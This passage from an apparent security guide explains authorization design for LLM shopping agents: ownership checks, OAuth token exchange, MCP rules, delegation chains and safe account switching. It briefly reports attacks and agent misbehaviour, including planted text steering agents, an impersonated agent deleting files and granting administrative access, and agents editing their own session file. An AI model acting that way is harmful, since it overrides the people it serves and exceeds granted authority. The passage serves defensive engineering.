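Other researchers control agents with broader rules. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, a system based on mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that users and programs cannot change. SEAgent labels every agent, tool and document database, and keeps a graph of how information moves between them. It then uses rules to decide whether to allow a path, block it or ask the user. No attack succeeded in the paper's benchmark tests.

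One of their examples is a smart home in which a guest tries to make the agent open the front door. Labels suit this case because the guest isn't allowed to use the door tool at all. In Ana's shop, a refund on her order and a refund on Ben's involve the same agent, tool and database, so they have the same labels and differ only in the order number. To separate them, the shop would have to label each order with its owner, and the rule would become an ownership check.

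Ji and colleagues also define privilege escalation as any action beyond the smallest set needed to fulfil the user's request. Read literally, that definition does not cover Ana's case, because fulfilling her request requires changing Ben's account. But they treat a malicious user's messages as a possible attack.

Labels are more useful when calls that are each permitted cause harm in combination. Zhou and Zhang note that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it. An ownership check might allow an agent to read Ana's documents and, separately, to send email. A rule on the path between the two calls could stop the agent from emailing the documents to an outsider.

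*ToolFence* (2026) uses a second language model to judge each call. The judge receives the user's request and a label showing whether each argument came from the user, a tool or the agent's own model. It is instructed to treat a value from the user as strong support for the call. This makes sense as a defence against planted text, such as an unfamiliar account number in a document. But Ana typed the number of Ben's order herself, so the label would count in favour of her refund. Comparing calls with the user's wishes therefore can't replace looking up who owns the order.

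### What an ownership check lets through

The check has no effect on actions that don't pass through it. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026), in *guardscope*, list 15 ways in which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool, a command-line program or a scheduled job. A gateway in front of the tool servers covers between one and three of them, depending on how the company sets it up. Monitoring in the operating system covers nearly all, but its records lack the content of a call, so it could not compare an order's owner with the customer. (Their own experiments exercised only four of the 15 routes, and the rest of the comparison comes from analysis of the designs.)

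Kodathala tested two agent products. When their built-in tools for commands, files and web access were left on, the model performed the sensitive action with those tools and never used the gateway. A customer-service agent rarely needs a command line, so the shop can remove it.

Planted text, for example in a product review, can still make the agent act on Ana's own account. *AI Agents Security*, another post on the blog that describes RavenDB, recommends giving an agent exactly the user's access, so that asking for a neighbour's orders works no better than editing a user ID in a web address. Readers objected that an agent could still be tricked into buying gift cards with the customer's money. The blogger replied that it is serious when a swindler fools either a bank customer or a bank teller, but only the teller can give away other people's money. Spending limits and confirmations can reduce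 the harm to the customer.

Checking ownership also does little to limit amounts or repetition. Twenty refunds on Ana's own orders may each be permissible and still add up to fraud. Kodathala notes that this type of check cannot stop such sequences, or harmful actions that an owner is authorized to take.

The protection is weakest for people with wide access, such as a support employee who may open every customer's record. The shop can limit that access by tying the session to the customer whose case the employee has open and refusing tool calls about anyone else until the employee deliberately opens another case.

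## Passing the user's identity to the services behind the tools

When the support agent calls the order service with its single service credential, the order service can verify only that the call came from the support agent. Calls made for Ana look the same as calls made for Ben, so the order service can't check whether the customer owns the order. The shop can check ownership in its own dispatcher, but that doesn't cover calls that bypass the dispatcher, such as those from a forgotten script or a second agent.

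As a quick repair, the dispatcher can add the customer's name to each call. This gives the order service a name to compare, but any program with the service credential could write Ben's name instead of Ana's. A delegated token is harder to misuse because a separate authorization server signs it. If an agent changes the name, the signature is no longer valid.

### Exchanging Ana's login for a delegated token

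OAuth is a family of standards that let an application act for a user without the user's password. One of these, *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), defines how a program can trade one token for another that suits a different service.

At login, the shop's authorization server issues a signed token that names Ana. The agent's software stores this token with the session record and keeps it out of the model's context. When the model proposes a refund, the software asks the authorization server for a new token. Apart from labels for the types of token, the request has these main parts:

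| Part of the request | In the shop | Required by the standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Grant type | A fixed value that marks the request as a token exchange | Yes |
| Subject token | Ana's token from the login | Yes |
| Actor token | The support agent's own token | No |
| Audience or resource | The order service | No |
| Scope | Permission to write orders | No |

The shop should always include the optional parts. Without an actor token, the exchange can only produce a token for what Jones and colleagues call impersonation. That token names only Ana, so the order service can't distinguish the agent from her. With an actor token, the authorization server can issue a token for delegation, which names Ana as the person represented and the agent as the one acting. An ownership check works with either kind of token, but only delegation lets the shop find out later whether Ana or the agent cancelled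 an order.

The authorization server must validate Ana's token, and the agent's if there is one. In practice this means checking the signature, issuer and expiry, although the standard leaves the details to each type of token. The server must also decide whether this agent may act for Ana. To help with that decision, her login token can include a "may_act" field, which names an actor that may represent her.

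The standard lets each company decide whether the program that requests an exchange must authenticate itself. The shop should require this. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for other tokens.

### The token for Ana's session

The new token for Ana's refund might contain these fields:

```
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "aud": "order-service",
  "sub": "ana",
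  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "scope": "orders:write",
  "nbf": 1796464800,
  "exp": 1796465100
}
```

| Field | Meaning | What the order service does with it |
|---|---|---|
| iss | The issuer, here the shop's authorization server | Verifies the signature with that server's key |
| aud | The audience, or the service that may accept the token | Rejects the token if it names another service |
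| sub | The subject, on whose behalf the agent acts | Compares Ana with the owner of the order |
| act | The actor that uses the token | Checks that this agent may make such calls, and logs its name |
| scope | The permitted kinds of operation | Rejects operations outside the scope |
| nbf, exp | The start and end of the token's validity | Rejects the token outside this period |

The times count seconds since the start of 1970, and this token is valid for five minutes. The example tokens in the standard last between one minute and one hour. A real shop would use a permanent internal ID as the subject, since names and email addresses can change. The authorization server would not normally issue a refresh token, which lets a program obtain new tokens after the original login has expired. The support agent doesn't need one because it works only while Ana is there.

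The shop also has to withdraw the old service credential. If the order service still accepts that credential for every account, a tool whose developer forgot the exchange will keep working, and nobody will notice that its calls don't identify a customer.

### Permission to write orders does not say whose orders

Suppose Ana again asks for a refund on order 7315, which belongs to Ben. Her token has a valid signature, names the order service as its audience and permits writing orders. The order service must still refuse. For a token T, an operation r and an order x, it should allow the call only if

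valid(T) ∧ r ∈ scope(T) ∧ [owner(x) = sub(T) ∨ grant(owner(x), sub(T), r, x)].

The token must be valid, its scope must include the operation, and Ana must either own the order or have its owner's permission to perform that operation on it. An OAuth library can usually check the token and its scope. The shop has to write the ownership check itself, because only its own records show who placed the order.

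That check must use the subject rather than the actor. If the order service checks whether the support agent may refund order 7315, the check passes, and the shop is no better off than it was with the service credential.

Scopes can also combine in ways that a developer did not intend. Jones and colleagues explain that a request listing several scopes and several services covers every scope at every service. An agent that needs to read customer profiles and write orders might request "read" and "write" at both services. It would then hold four permissions, including one to change profiles. The agent can avoid this by making a separate token exchange for each service.

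A more detailed permission could name the order. Surapani and colleagues point to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that describes a particular transaction, such as a refund of $40 on one order. But the authorization server then has to check who owns the order before it signs the token, so the extension moves the ownership check without removing it.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

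The current version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) dates from July 28, 2026. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) contains the main rules on tokens, but support for authorization is optional. Servers that support it and communicate over HTTP are advised, but not required, to follow the specification. Those that do follow it must meet its strict requirements.

The advice for a local server that communicates through standard input and output is to take its credentials from its environment instead. A shop that runs its order tools this way could therefore use one service credential for all customers without breaking the protocol's authorization rules.

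The table also draws on the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) and the Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*.

| Situation | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| A client requests a token | It names the server that will receive the token | It asks only for the scopes it needs |
| A server receives a token | It rejects tokens meant for any other service | If a scope is missing, it names the scopes that the operation needs |
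| A server calls another service | It never forwards the client's token | None |
| A token might leak | Clients and servers store tokens securely | The authorization server issues short-lived tokens |
| A server keeps data between calls | It does not treat possession of an identifier for that data as authentication | It makes the identifier hard to guess and ties it to the authenticated user |

Forwarding Ana's token would identify her to the order service, but it is banned because the order service would have to accept a token meant for the MCP server. Any other service that received Ana's token could then use it to call the order service too. The order service might also record the call under the wrong program in its logs.

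The protocol instead requires a separate token for the order service, but that token doesn't have to identify Ana. An MCP server can check her token correctly and then call the order service with its own credential, so the order service again can't tell that the request is for Ana. Token exchange would solve this, but it is not among the standards the protocol's authorization rules build on. According to tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026), a request to add explicit support for it was still open in May 2026, and companies were improvising.

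Earlier versions of the protocol could identify a series of calls by a session number in a header. The version that the Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in July removed that header, so each request is now independent. To keep data between requests, such as a shopping cart, a server creates an identifier called a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. Ana's login to the shop is separate and works as before.

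With this design, Ana can put someone else's handle into the conversation, just as she can name Ben's order. The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, storing the data under both the handle and the user's ID from the verified token. If Ana supplies the handle of Ben's cart, the server looks for that handle under her ID and finds nothing. The protocol does require a server with authorization to verify every request.

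The July version also puts the tool's name in a header, so that a gateway in front of the server can make decisions without reading the message body. The gateway can block a tool that Ana isn't allowed to use, which is capability gating. It can't block a refund on Ben's order from the header alone, because the order number is in the body.

An agent may also gain permissions during a conversation. When a server rejects a call because a scope is missing, the protocol recommends that the client request a new token with both the old scopes and the missing ones. (In the protocol, this is called step-up authorization. Step-up authentication instead requires stronger proof of identity.) After one refund, Ana's agent may therefore keep permission to write orders while it answers questions that require only reading.

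Many deployed servers don't follow even the basic rules. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), cited by Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) in *Delegation Without Trust*, covered 7,973 live servers. Over 40% offered tools without authentication, and all 119 servers tested with OAuth had at least one authentication flaw.

### Following Ana through a second agent

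In a larger shop, the support agent might hand refunds to a separate refund agent. Surapani and colleagues sort the parties in such a chain into five layers: the human user (Ana), the operator that sets up the agents (the shop), the main agent (the support agent), its sub-agents (the refund agent), and the tools or services at the end (the payment service). The chain should start with Ana's authority, within limits the shop sets, and no layer should pass on more authority than it received.

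Permissions did grow in the invoice example, where the finance agent never received the user's read-only limit. Delegated tokens could have prevented the payment. The main agent would have held a read-only token, and the authorization server could have refused to exchange it for one that permits payments. This defense works only if the payment service requires a delegated token and the finance agent has no standing credential of its own.

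In the shop, the support agent exchanges Ana's login token for one addressed to the refund agent. The refund agent exchanges that for a token addressed to the payment service:

```
{
  "iss": "shop-login",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "refunds:create",
  "nbf": 1796464860,
  "exp": 1796465100
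}
```

Ana is still the subject. The outer "act" field identifies the refund agent, which now uses the token, and the inner one identifies the support agent, which passed on the task. The standard requires the payment service to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current actor, so the earlier actor is included only for information. If the shop wants the refund agent to work only for the support agent, the authorization server must enforce that rule during the exchange.

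The authorization server also has to make sure that permissions don't grow. If S₀ is the set of permissions in Ana's login token and Sₖ is the set after k exchanges, the chain should satisfy

Sₙ ⊆ … ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₀.

Token exchange lets a program request a smaller scope, but the server may or may not refuse a larger one, depending on its policy. Even the smallest scope may permit refunds on anybody's order, so the payment service, or the order service on its behalf, must still look up who owns the order.

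The standard also doesn't fully specify how different systems should describe the chain. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that it lacks common rules for preserving and validating the chain through several exchanges. The paper proposes six formats, some of which disclose only part of the chain. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to name the actor in several kinds of OAuth token. Both are individual drafts submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, and the April version of McGuinness's draft expired on November 1, 2026. A shop that controls all its agents can choose its own format, but if another company runs the refund agent, the two companies have to agree on one.

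### Eight requirements and the standards that meet them

Dantuluri and Sundi propose a strict test for such chains. They assume that an attacker controls everything the model writes and ask whether the agent can exceed the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it. The test suits Ana's case because a shop that passes it doesn't need to know how easily she can persuade the model.

They derive eight requirements from this test and rate existing standards against them. The table includes macaroons and Biscuit, two kinds of token whose permissions a holder can narrow without contacting a server.

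| Requirement | Token exchange | Macaroons | Biscuit | MCP authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority traceable to a human's grant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Each delegation can only narrow authority | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| A stolen token is useless to another program | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Short-lived credentials | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Automatic replacement of keys | No | No | No | No |
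| Prompt revocation along the chain | No | No | Partly | No |
| Complete, tamper-evident records | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Decisions made outside the model | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |

None of these standards meets every requirement, so a shop has to combine several. The individual ratings are less certain, because they reflect Dantuluri and Sundi's own reading of the specifications, and another table in their paper rates MCP differently on keys, revocation and records. "No" can also mean that a standard leaves a requirement to be met elsewhere. Token exchange, for example, doesn't specify where a shop must make its decisions, so the shop can still make them outside the model.

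Surapani and colleagues disagree with one of the ratings. They find that capability tokens, in which they include macaroons, do nothing to attribute a call to a verified chain of principals. The two papers probably mean different things by tracing authority. A macaroon can prove that it descends from an original grant, but the restrictions that agents add to it don't have to identify who added them.

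### A new exchange at each hop or a token the holder can narrow

A macaroon relies on a keyed hash, a short code that only someone with the right key can compute. The issuer starts with a secret key K and an identifier for the token. Each holder can then add a restriction cᵢ and compute a new code:

h₀ = HMAC(K, identifier), hᵢ = HMAC(hᵢ₋₁, cᵢ).

The holder passes on all the restrictions but only the latest code. The support agent could add "refunds only" and the refund agent could add "until 10:05". Neither can remove an earlier restriction, because that would require an earlier code, which it never received and can't work out from the later one. The payment service knows K, so it repeats the calculation and compares the result with the code it received.

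This saves a trip to the authorization server at each hop. Dantuluri and Sundi measured about 5.4 microseconds for an exchange and 2.6 microseconds for checking a call, but they ran their small program on a laptop, and these times are too short to include a trip over a network. If an exchange over a network took 20 milliseconds, Ana's two exchanges would add 40 milliseconds to her refund, which is still short compared with the hundreds of milliseconds or more that a model takes to respond. A bigger drawback is that agents can't obtain new tokens while the authorization server is down.

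Revocation is difficult with both designs. Jones and colleagues explain that an exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling Ana's login token does not by default cancel the refund agent's token. A short lifetime limits the damage, provided that no token outlives the one it came from:

expₖ₊₁ ≤ expₖ.

Without this rule, the refund agent might keep its access after Ana's login ended by repeatedly exchanging a valid token for a fresh one. With macaroons, a service can reject all the narrowed copies at once by checking the original's identifier against a list of cancelled tokens. But a service that checks tokens offline to save time won't have an up-to-date list.

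Token exchanges are better for record-keeping because the authorization server handles every hop and can log who requested which permission for whom. When agents narrow a token themselves, the issuer has no record of it, so the shop has to reconstruct the path from the tokens that reach its services.

Dantuluri and Sundi combined the two designs in a broker, a program that issues a narrower token at each hop, ties it to the receiving agent and checks every tool call. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. In their tests, the broker withstood 11 attacks on its design, including one that used a token whose parent had been revoked, and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. A stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim agent's identity, as expected from the design.

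Dantuluri and Sundi also simulated 2,000 chains in which an attacker controlled a sub-agent. The sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated company with one broad credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. They acknowledge that this difference depends on how narrowly each task is defined. If a task in Ana's shop were "refund an order", without an order number or an ownership check, the sub-agent could still refund Ben's order.

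Exchanging tokens at each hop is the better choice for the shop because its refunds involve only two exchanges and it runs the authorization server itself. Tokens that agents can narrow are a better fit for long chains or for services that must work without a connection to the issuer.

### Records that name both the user and the agent

With delegated tokens, a payment service that checks ownership could record Ana's attempt to refund Ben's order like this:

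```
time:      2026-12-05 10:02:11 UTC
user:      ana
agent:     refund-agent
called by: support-agent
call:      refund, order 7315
scope:     refunds:create
decision:  denied, order belongs to ben, no grant
```

Many companies apparently can't produce such a record. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. They consider a call with valid credentials but no such record more dangerous than an unauthenticated one, because it looks legitimate.

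They also recommend recording the task the user approved, the data the tool returned, and the chain of delegation at the time of the call. These details could help a thief as well as an investigator, so the shop should remove sensitive ones and limit who can read the log. It should copy only the relevant fields from a token, never the token itself, because anyone who finds a valid token may be able to use it. The agents must not be able to edit the log, or an attacker who controls one could erase the evidence.

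A complete record may still not settle a dispute with Ana. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that someone's key signed a delegation from proof that a person intended a particular result. If the agent cancels one of Ana's own orders and she denies asking for it, the token shows that the agent acted under her login. The shop needs the conversation or, better, a separate confirmation from her to find out whether she wanted the cancellation.

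## Switching accounts: fresh verification and a new session

The ownership check and the delegated token both take the customer's identity from the session, so they work only while the person typing is the one logged in. Suppose Ana logs in on a tablet she shares with Ben and asks the shop's agent about her orders. Ben then takes the tablet, writes that he is Ben and asks where his parcel is. The agent can't tell whether Ben wrote this message or Ana wrote it to see Ben's orders. If the agent accepts the claim, any customer can read any other customer's orders. If it simply refuses, Ben has to work out how to log Ana out.

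The shop can serve honest couples safely if it lets the agent request an account switch but allows only its identity system, the software behind the login page, to complete it.

### Four states of a conversation

At any moment the conversation is in one of four states, and only certain events move it to another.

| State | What the agent may do | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Answer from public pages, such as product descriptions, and offer a login | The identity system confirms a login |
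| Verified as Ana | Use tools on Ana's account and on accounts whose owners have granted her access | Ana logs out, the session times out, or someone requests a switch |
| Switch requested | Explain the login, but call no tool that reads or changes an account | The identity system confirms Ben's login, the customer cancels, or ten minutes pass |
| Verified as Ben | Use tools on Ben's account and on accounts whose owners have granted him access | The same events as for Ana |

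The dispatcher reads the state from the session record and refuses any tool that the state doesn't permit. The model's only part in the switch is to call a tool named "request switch", which takes no arguments. The tool opens the login page, where Ben enters his own username. Because the model never names an account, nobody can use the agent to send login codes to strangers or to find out who is a customer. Ana can still type Ben's username on the login page, as anyone can, but the page's usual limits apply.

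If Ben cancels or the ten minutes pass, the shop doesn't know who is holding the tablet. It should resume Ana's session only after she enters her password or uses her fingerprint. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) similarly allow a user to reauthenticate after a period of inactivity with one factor plus the session secret. Ben needs a full login to reach his own account, because the session secret in the browser comes from Ana's login and is no evidence of his identity.

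An agent that relies on its own judgement to identify users may make mistakes when the conversation moves to a new channel. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which an impostor took the display name of an agent's owner. In the original channel, the agent detected the impostor because the account's permanent user ID was wrong. In a new channel, it relied on the name and the tone of the messages, and it deleted files and handed over administrative access. Checking identity against a session record outside the model would have produced the same result in both channels.

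### What counts as fresh proof

Re-authentication normally confirms that the same person is still there. For accounts with two-factor login, NIST recommends a new login at least every 24 hours and after an hour without activity. At the highest level of assurance, the limits are 12 hours overall and 15 minutes without activity. If Ana re-authenticates, the shop has newer evidence that she is Ana, but this doesn't give her access to Ben's account. Switching to his account requires his own password, device or security key.

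If the shop sends a login code, the code must go to a phone that was on file for account 2002 before the conversation began. The identity system looks up the number itself, so no address or number from the chat can change where the code goes. In the Instagram takeovers, the attackers supplied the address. Changing the registered number needs protection too, or Ana could replace it first. NIST treats such a change as adding a new way to log in. This requires a login at the strongest level the account supports, or at the new method's level if that is lower, and a separate notice to the owner.

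A code must have at least six digits, expire within ten minutes and work only once. NIST prohibits sending the code by email, since a password alone may open the mailbox, but permits email for account recovery. It also prohibits security questions and voice comparison. The rule on voice comparison affects shops whose agents answer the telephone.

A correct code does not prove that Ben is the one logging in. Ana could open the login page, phone Ben pretending to work for the shop, and ask him to read out the code he has just received. With a passkey, a cryptographic key on his device that works only with the shop's real site, Ben has no code to read out. A code for Ben may also arrive on a family phone that Ana uses, because NIST advises public services not to stop several people from registering the same device. In that case, the shop should also require Ben's password.

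### Step-up authentication for one action

Sometimes Ana stays on her own account but requests a sensitive action, such as a $900 refund. Step-up authentication requires stronger or more recent proof of her identity for that action. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) defines how a service can request this proof.

The order service receives the refund request with Ana's token and refuses it with the error "insufficient_user_authentication". The refusal can specify acceptable kinds of login in "acr_values" and the longest permitted time since the login, in seconds, in "max_age". The agent's software sends Ana to the authorization server, which asks her to log in again and issues a new token. The software then repeats the request.

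The new token records the kind of login in a field called "acr" and the time of the login in "auth_time". Renewing a token doesn't change either field. Suppose Ana logs in at 9:00, her software renews the token at 9:58, and she requests the refund at 10:00. If the login can be at most 300 seconds old, the order service must refuse, because the token is 120 seconds old but the login is 3,600 seconds old. If a developer checked the token's age instead, the service would accept a stale login. The delegated tokens that the shop's agents exchange also need both fields, copied from Ana's login.

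The protocol assumes that a session already exists and contains no rule for a change of user. On the shared tablet, Ben's saved password might complete a login that the shop requested from Ana. The new token T′ would then name Ben, while the conversation and the old token T belong to Ana. The agent's software therefore has to compare the subjects:

sub(T′) = sub(T) means a step-up, and sub(T′) ≠ sub(T) means a switch.

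In a switch, the software must end Ana's session and must not repeat her request.

The order service should check that the user owns an order before it requires step-up authentication. If Ana requests a refund on Ben's order and the service requires a newer login, she learns that the order exists. She can also meet the requirement by logging in again as herself. Bertocci and Campbell warn of a related leak, in which requiring unusually strong logins reveals which users have high privileges.

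Surapani and colleagues warn that frequent demands for verification tire users and lead to broad "remember my approval" permissions, while too few leave old authority in place. The shop could reserve step-up verification for large refunds, new contact details, new payment cards and new access grants.

### Delivering the result and counting failures

Verifying the user's identity is useless if the model can forge the result. The identity system should therefore write the new session record itself and send the new session secret directly to the browser, through a login page separate from the chat. The agent learns only that a new session exists. Baig and colleagues' agents edited the file that named their current hotel, which is a reason to deny the agent any write access to the session record.

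The same principle applies to confirmations of single actions. AI Village's *Meta AI Agent Account Takeover* describes three designs in which a confirmation link goes to the address on file and the agent never receives the secret in the link. In the first, the agent only starts the shop's ordinary verification process. In the second, the tool does not run without the secret. In the third, which AI Village prefers, a policy layer stands between the agent and all tools.

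The example code for that third design mistakenly skips the ownership check for email changes and sends the confirmation to the requester. Ana could ask to change Ben's email address and approve the change from her own mailbox, unless the code that handles the confirmation checks ownership. The confirmation has to go to the target account's owner.

The shop also has to keep a single count of failed logins for the target account across the website, chat and telephone. NIST allows at most 100 consecutive failures with one login method on one account, which gives an attacker about a 0.01% chance of guessing a random six-digit code. If the three channels have separate counters, the attacker gets 300 guesses and a 0.03% chance. Storing the counter in the conversation is far worse, because every new conversation resets it. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, an attacker with a million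 guesses has a 63% chance. The counter also must not reset when someone requests a new code.

If the limit on failed attempts is strict, Ana could lock Ben out by failing on purpose. NIST suggests bot checks and waiting times that grow from 30 seconds to an hour. When the limit is reached, the service disables the method under attack, so Ben can still log in with a passkey if all the failed attempts used codes. An attacker can also flood Ben with verification messages and then write to him pretending to be support. AI Village recommends limiting the number of messages and merging repeated requests into a single active one.

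### What must end with Ana's session

After a correct login, Ben can still receive Ana's data from whatever her session left behind.

| What Ana leaves behind | What could go wrong for Ben or Ana | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | A tool keeps using Ana's token and shows Ben her orders | Deletes and revokes them |
| Cached records | A repeated search returns Ana's results | Stores results under the user's ID and deletes hers |
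| Conversation context | The agent answers Ben with details from Ana's orders | Starts with an empty context |
| Memory | A note about Ana's birthday present for Ben appears in a recommendation | Stores notes by user and loads only Ben's |
| Pending approvals | Ben's "yes" confirms a refund that the agent proposed to Ana | Cancels them |
| Calls in progress | A call prepared for Ana acts on Ben's account | Refuses them where they would take effect |

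Revoking a token doesn't remove what the agent has already read. If Ana's permission to read her orders is cancelled, the orders are still in the text given to the model. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) therefore proposes that a session that has held access to sensitive data stays marked after the access ends, because the information remains in the context. The mark disappears only when the system discards the context, and the rule assumes that memory and caches are discarded too. Agents that help with the task inherit the mark, and an agent can't clear it by asking for a new session. The design hasn't been tested experimentally, but the reason for it is hard to dispute.

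An agent's long-term memory can leak private information even without an attacker. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) considers a personal agent shared by several students in a laboratory. One student asks it to remember a medical appointment on Friday. Another student later asks who is free on Friday, and the first student's private information shapes the answer. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, lists such leaks among the main failures of stored permissions. Only 72 of the 435 works it covers deal with authority.

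The evidence about old approvals is better. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied permissions that outlast the situation in which a user granted them. They ran the same attacks with no stored approvals and with approvals that the user had given during earlier, harmless tasks. The stored approvals raised the attack success rate by up to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the model, in 508 simulated cases, and by an average of 24.9 points in 55 cases with the coding agents Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose.

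In those experiments, the user stayed the same and only the task or its surroundings changed. Switching to a new user is a bigger change because Ben never gave the approvals. But the attacks involved planted content and coding tools, so the figures don't predict how often a shop's agent would misuse Ana's approvals.

If Ana logged in to the shop through another company, ending her session at the shop does not end her session with that company. When Ben presses the login button, the company may confirm Ana's identity again without prompting him. NIST makes the shop responsible for deciding whether a login is recent enough, so the shop should request a new login and a choice of account.

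### A call that arrives after the switch

Ana asks the agent to cancel her latest order. The tool takes no account number because the shop fills in the account from the session, as advised earlier. The order service is slow, and Ben logs in while the call is waiting. In this version, the shop changes the user inside the existing session.

| Time | Event | Version on the call | Version of the session |
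|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The application sends Ana's conversation to the model | None yet | 4 |
| 10:00:04 | The model returns the call, which joins a queue | 4 | 4 |
| 10:00:15 | Ben opens the login page | 4 | 4 |
| 10:00:35 | The identity system confirms Ben's login | 4 | 5 |
| 10:00:40 | The call reaches the order service | 4 | 5 |

Without version numbers, the software fills in the session's current account, which is now 2002, and cancels Ben's latest order instead of the right person's. The ownership check passes because Ben owns that order, so the error gets through even though both safeguards work as designed.

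With version numbers, the order service compares 4 with 5 and refuses. A call c may take effect at time t only if

v(c) = v(s, t),

where v(c) is the number on the call and v(s, t) is the session's number at that time. The identity system raises the session's number whenever the verified principal changes. The application must record the number on the call when it sends the conversation to the model. If the dispatcher added it only when the call arrived, a call that the model wrote from Ana's conversation could receive Ben's number.

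The comparison and the cancellation also have to happen together. Otherwise Ben's login could fall between them:

```
in one database transaction:
    lock the session record
    if call.version != session.version:
        refuse
    cancel_latest_order(session.account)
```

The switch must take the same lock before changing the number, so the cancellation either finishes on Ana's account before the switch or doesn't happen. If the session record and the orders are in separate databases, one lock can't cover both. The order service then needs its own record of the oldest version it accepts, and the identity system must update that record before it starts Ben's session.

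Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, tested a similar method on coding agents, giving each temporary permission a number that became invalid when the permission ended. The system rejected all ten attempts to use an ended permission, while a comparison system with the same permissions but no way to end them allowed all ten. The test handled requests one at a time, so it did not include a race like the one between Ana's call and Ben's login. Santos-Grueiro notes that a system that handles simultaneous requests must repeat the check immediately before the action.

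Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show why a new number in the session record is not enough. They tested actions scheduled before permission for them was withdrawn. Two runs that only cancelled the task still accepted the late action, as did a run that changed the number but had no barrier at the service that carries out the action. Two runs with both the new number and the barrier rejected it, as did one after a restart and one with an outdated process. These were a handful of simulated runs without outside companies' services, but the failures follow from the design, because a service that never compares the numbers can't reject an old one.

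A tool result that arrives after the switch can also expose data, even if no record changes. For example, if the agent requested Ana's order history before the switch, the history could arrive afterwards and enter Ben's conversation. The application should compare the version numbers again before it adds a tool's result to the context.

Some of Ana's work should continue after the switch. If the shop has accepted her refund and put it in the overnight queue, with her account and her approval on record, the refund no longer depends on her session. Zhu and Wang similarly let work continue when it has another valid source of permission. They classify a result as indeterminate, rather than assuming success, when an outside payment company doesn't report whether it has stopped a payment. If this happens with Ana's refund, the shop should tell her it doesn't know whether the refund was stopped.

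### Why a new session is safer than a new user in the old one

In the timeline, the shop replaced Ana with Ben inside one session. It could instead end that session and open another with a new identifier and an empty context. The late call would then carry the identifier of a session that no longer exists, so the order service would refuse it.

If the session continues, every cache, token store and note carries over unless code removes it, so a developer who forgets one can leak Ana's data. In a new session, Ben receives only what code deliberately copies, such as the language setting, so an omission usually means that he has to repeat something. The shop still has to revoke Ana's tokens and stop her calls, because starting a new session for Ben doesn't do either.

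There is also a more general argument that permissions should stay fixed for the life of a conversation. Let C be the records in the context and R(u) the records that user u may read. If only u has used the conversation and has kept the same rights, then

C ⊆ R(u),

and the agent can't reveal anything to u that u may not read. When Ben replaces Ana, her orders remain in C but are not in R(Ben). Perfect checks on every later tool call can't repair this, because the agent can answer from the context without calling a tool.

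Snowflake, which sells a data platform, applies such a rule to agents. Its *Restricted Session Scope for agents* lets an administrator or user limit what an agent may do for a user, and nobody can loosen that limit from inside the session. *Restricted Session Scope* explains that a blocked agent tells the user that the chat is restricted and that broader access requires a new chat. However, an administrator can change the definition from elsewhere, and the change can affect sessions that are already open. The shop needs the same exception so that Ben can withdraw Ana's access without waiting for her to close the chat.

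Solace's *Sessions* documentation describes a product that connects agents to chat services and likewise opens a new session when a sender begins to act as a different user. On WhatsApp, the sender's phone number stays the same, so Solace identifies a session by the number and the session's start time. Solace accepts the session identifiers it issues to MCP clients only from the user who received them. *Anumati* (2026), a proposed protocol for recording consent between agents, also requires completely new consent when the human principal changes.

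Tying sessions to identity can cause trouble for honest users. In Microsoft Teams, the lookup that identifies a user sometimes fails briefly, and Solace found that this would split one chat into several sessions. It therefore ties each session to the chat's permanent identifier and the date. The shop should still refuse calls to account tools until it has identified the customer, even if the customer has to try again.

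Clearing the chat does not switch accounts. In *Homebot* (2026), an agent for the home, the "new" command cancels active work, clears the messages and empties the cache, but keeps the same session key. This is useful when Ana wants to start a new topic, but if Ben then typed a message in the shop's chat, the empty conversation would still belong to Ana. Homebot's voice sessions come closer to an account switch because each use of the wake word creates a new key, but the new key doesn't show who is speaking.

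### When an access grant is better than a switch

Many people have a good reason to use a second account. Whether they need to switch to it depends on whether they own it or are acting for its owner.

Ana might own both a private account and a business account. Switching between them is appropriate, and she can prove she owns each one by logging in to it. The shop could also let her link the two after she has logged in to both once. A menu outside the chat would then list both accounts, and choosing one would open a new session. She wouldn't have to enter a password to switch, and her private orders would still stay out of business conversations.

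Now suppose Ana is Ben's carer. If she logs in as Ben, she needs his password and can do everything he can, including change the password. The shop's records will show Ben as the author of whatever she does. An access grant avoids all this:

```
owner:       ben
grantee:     ana
account:     2002
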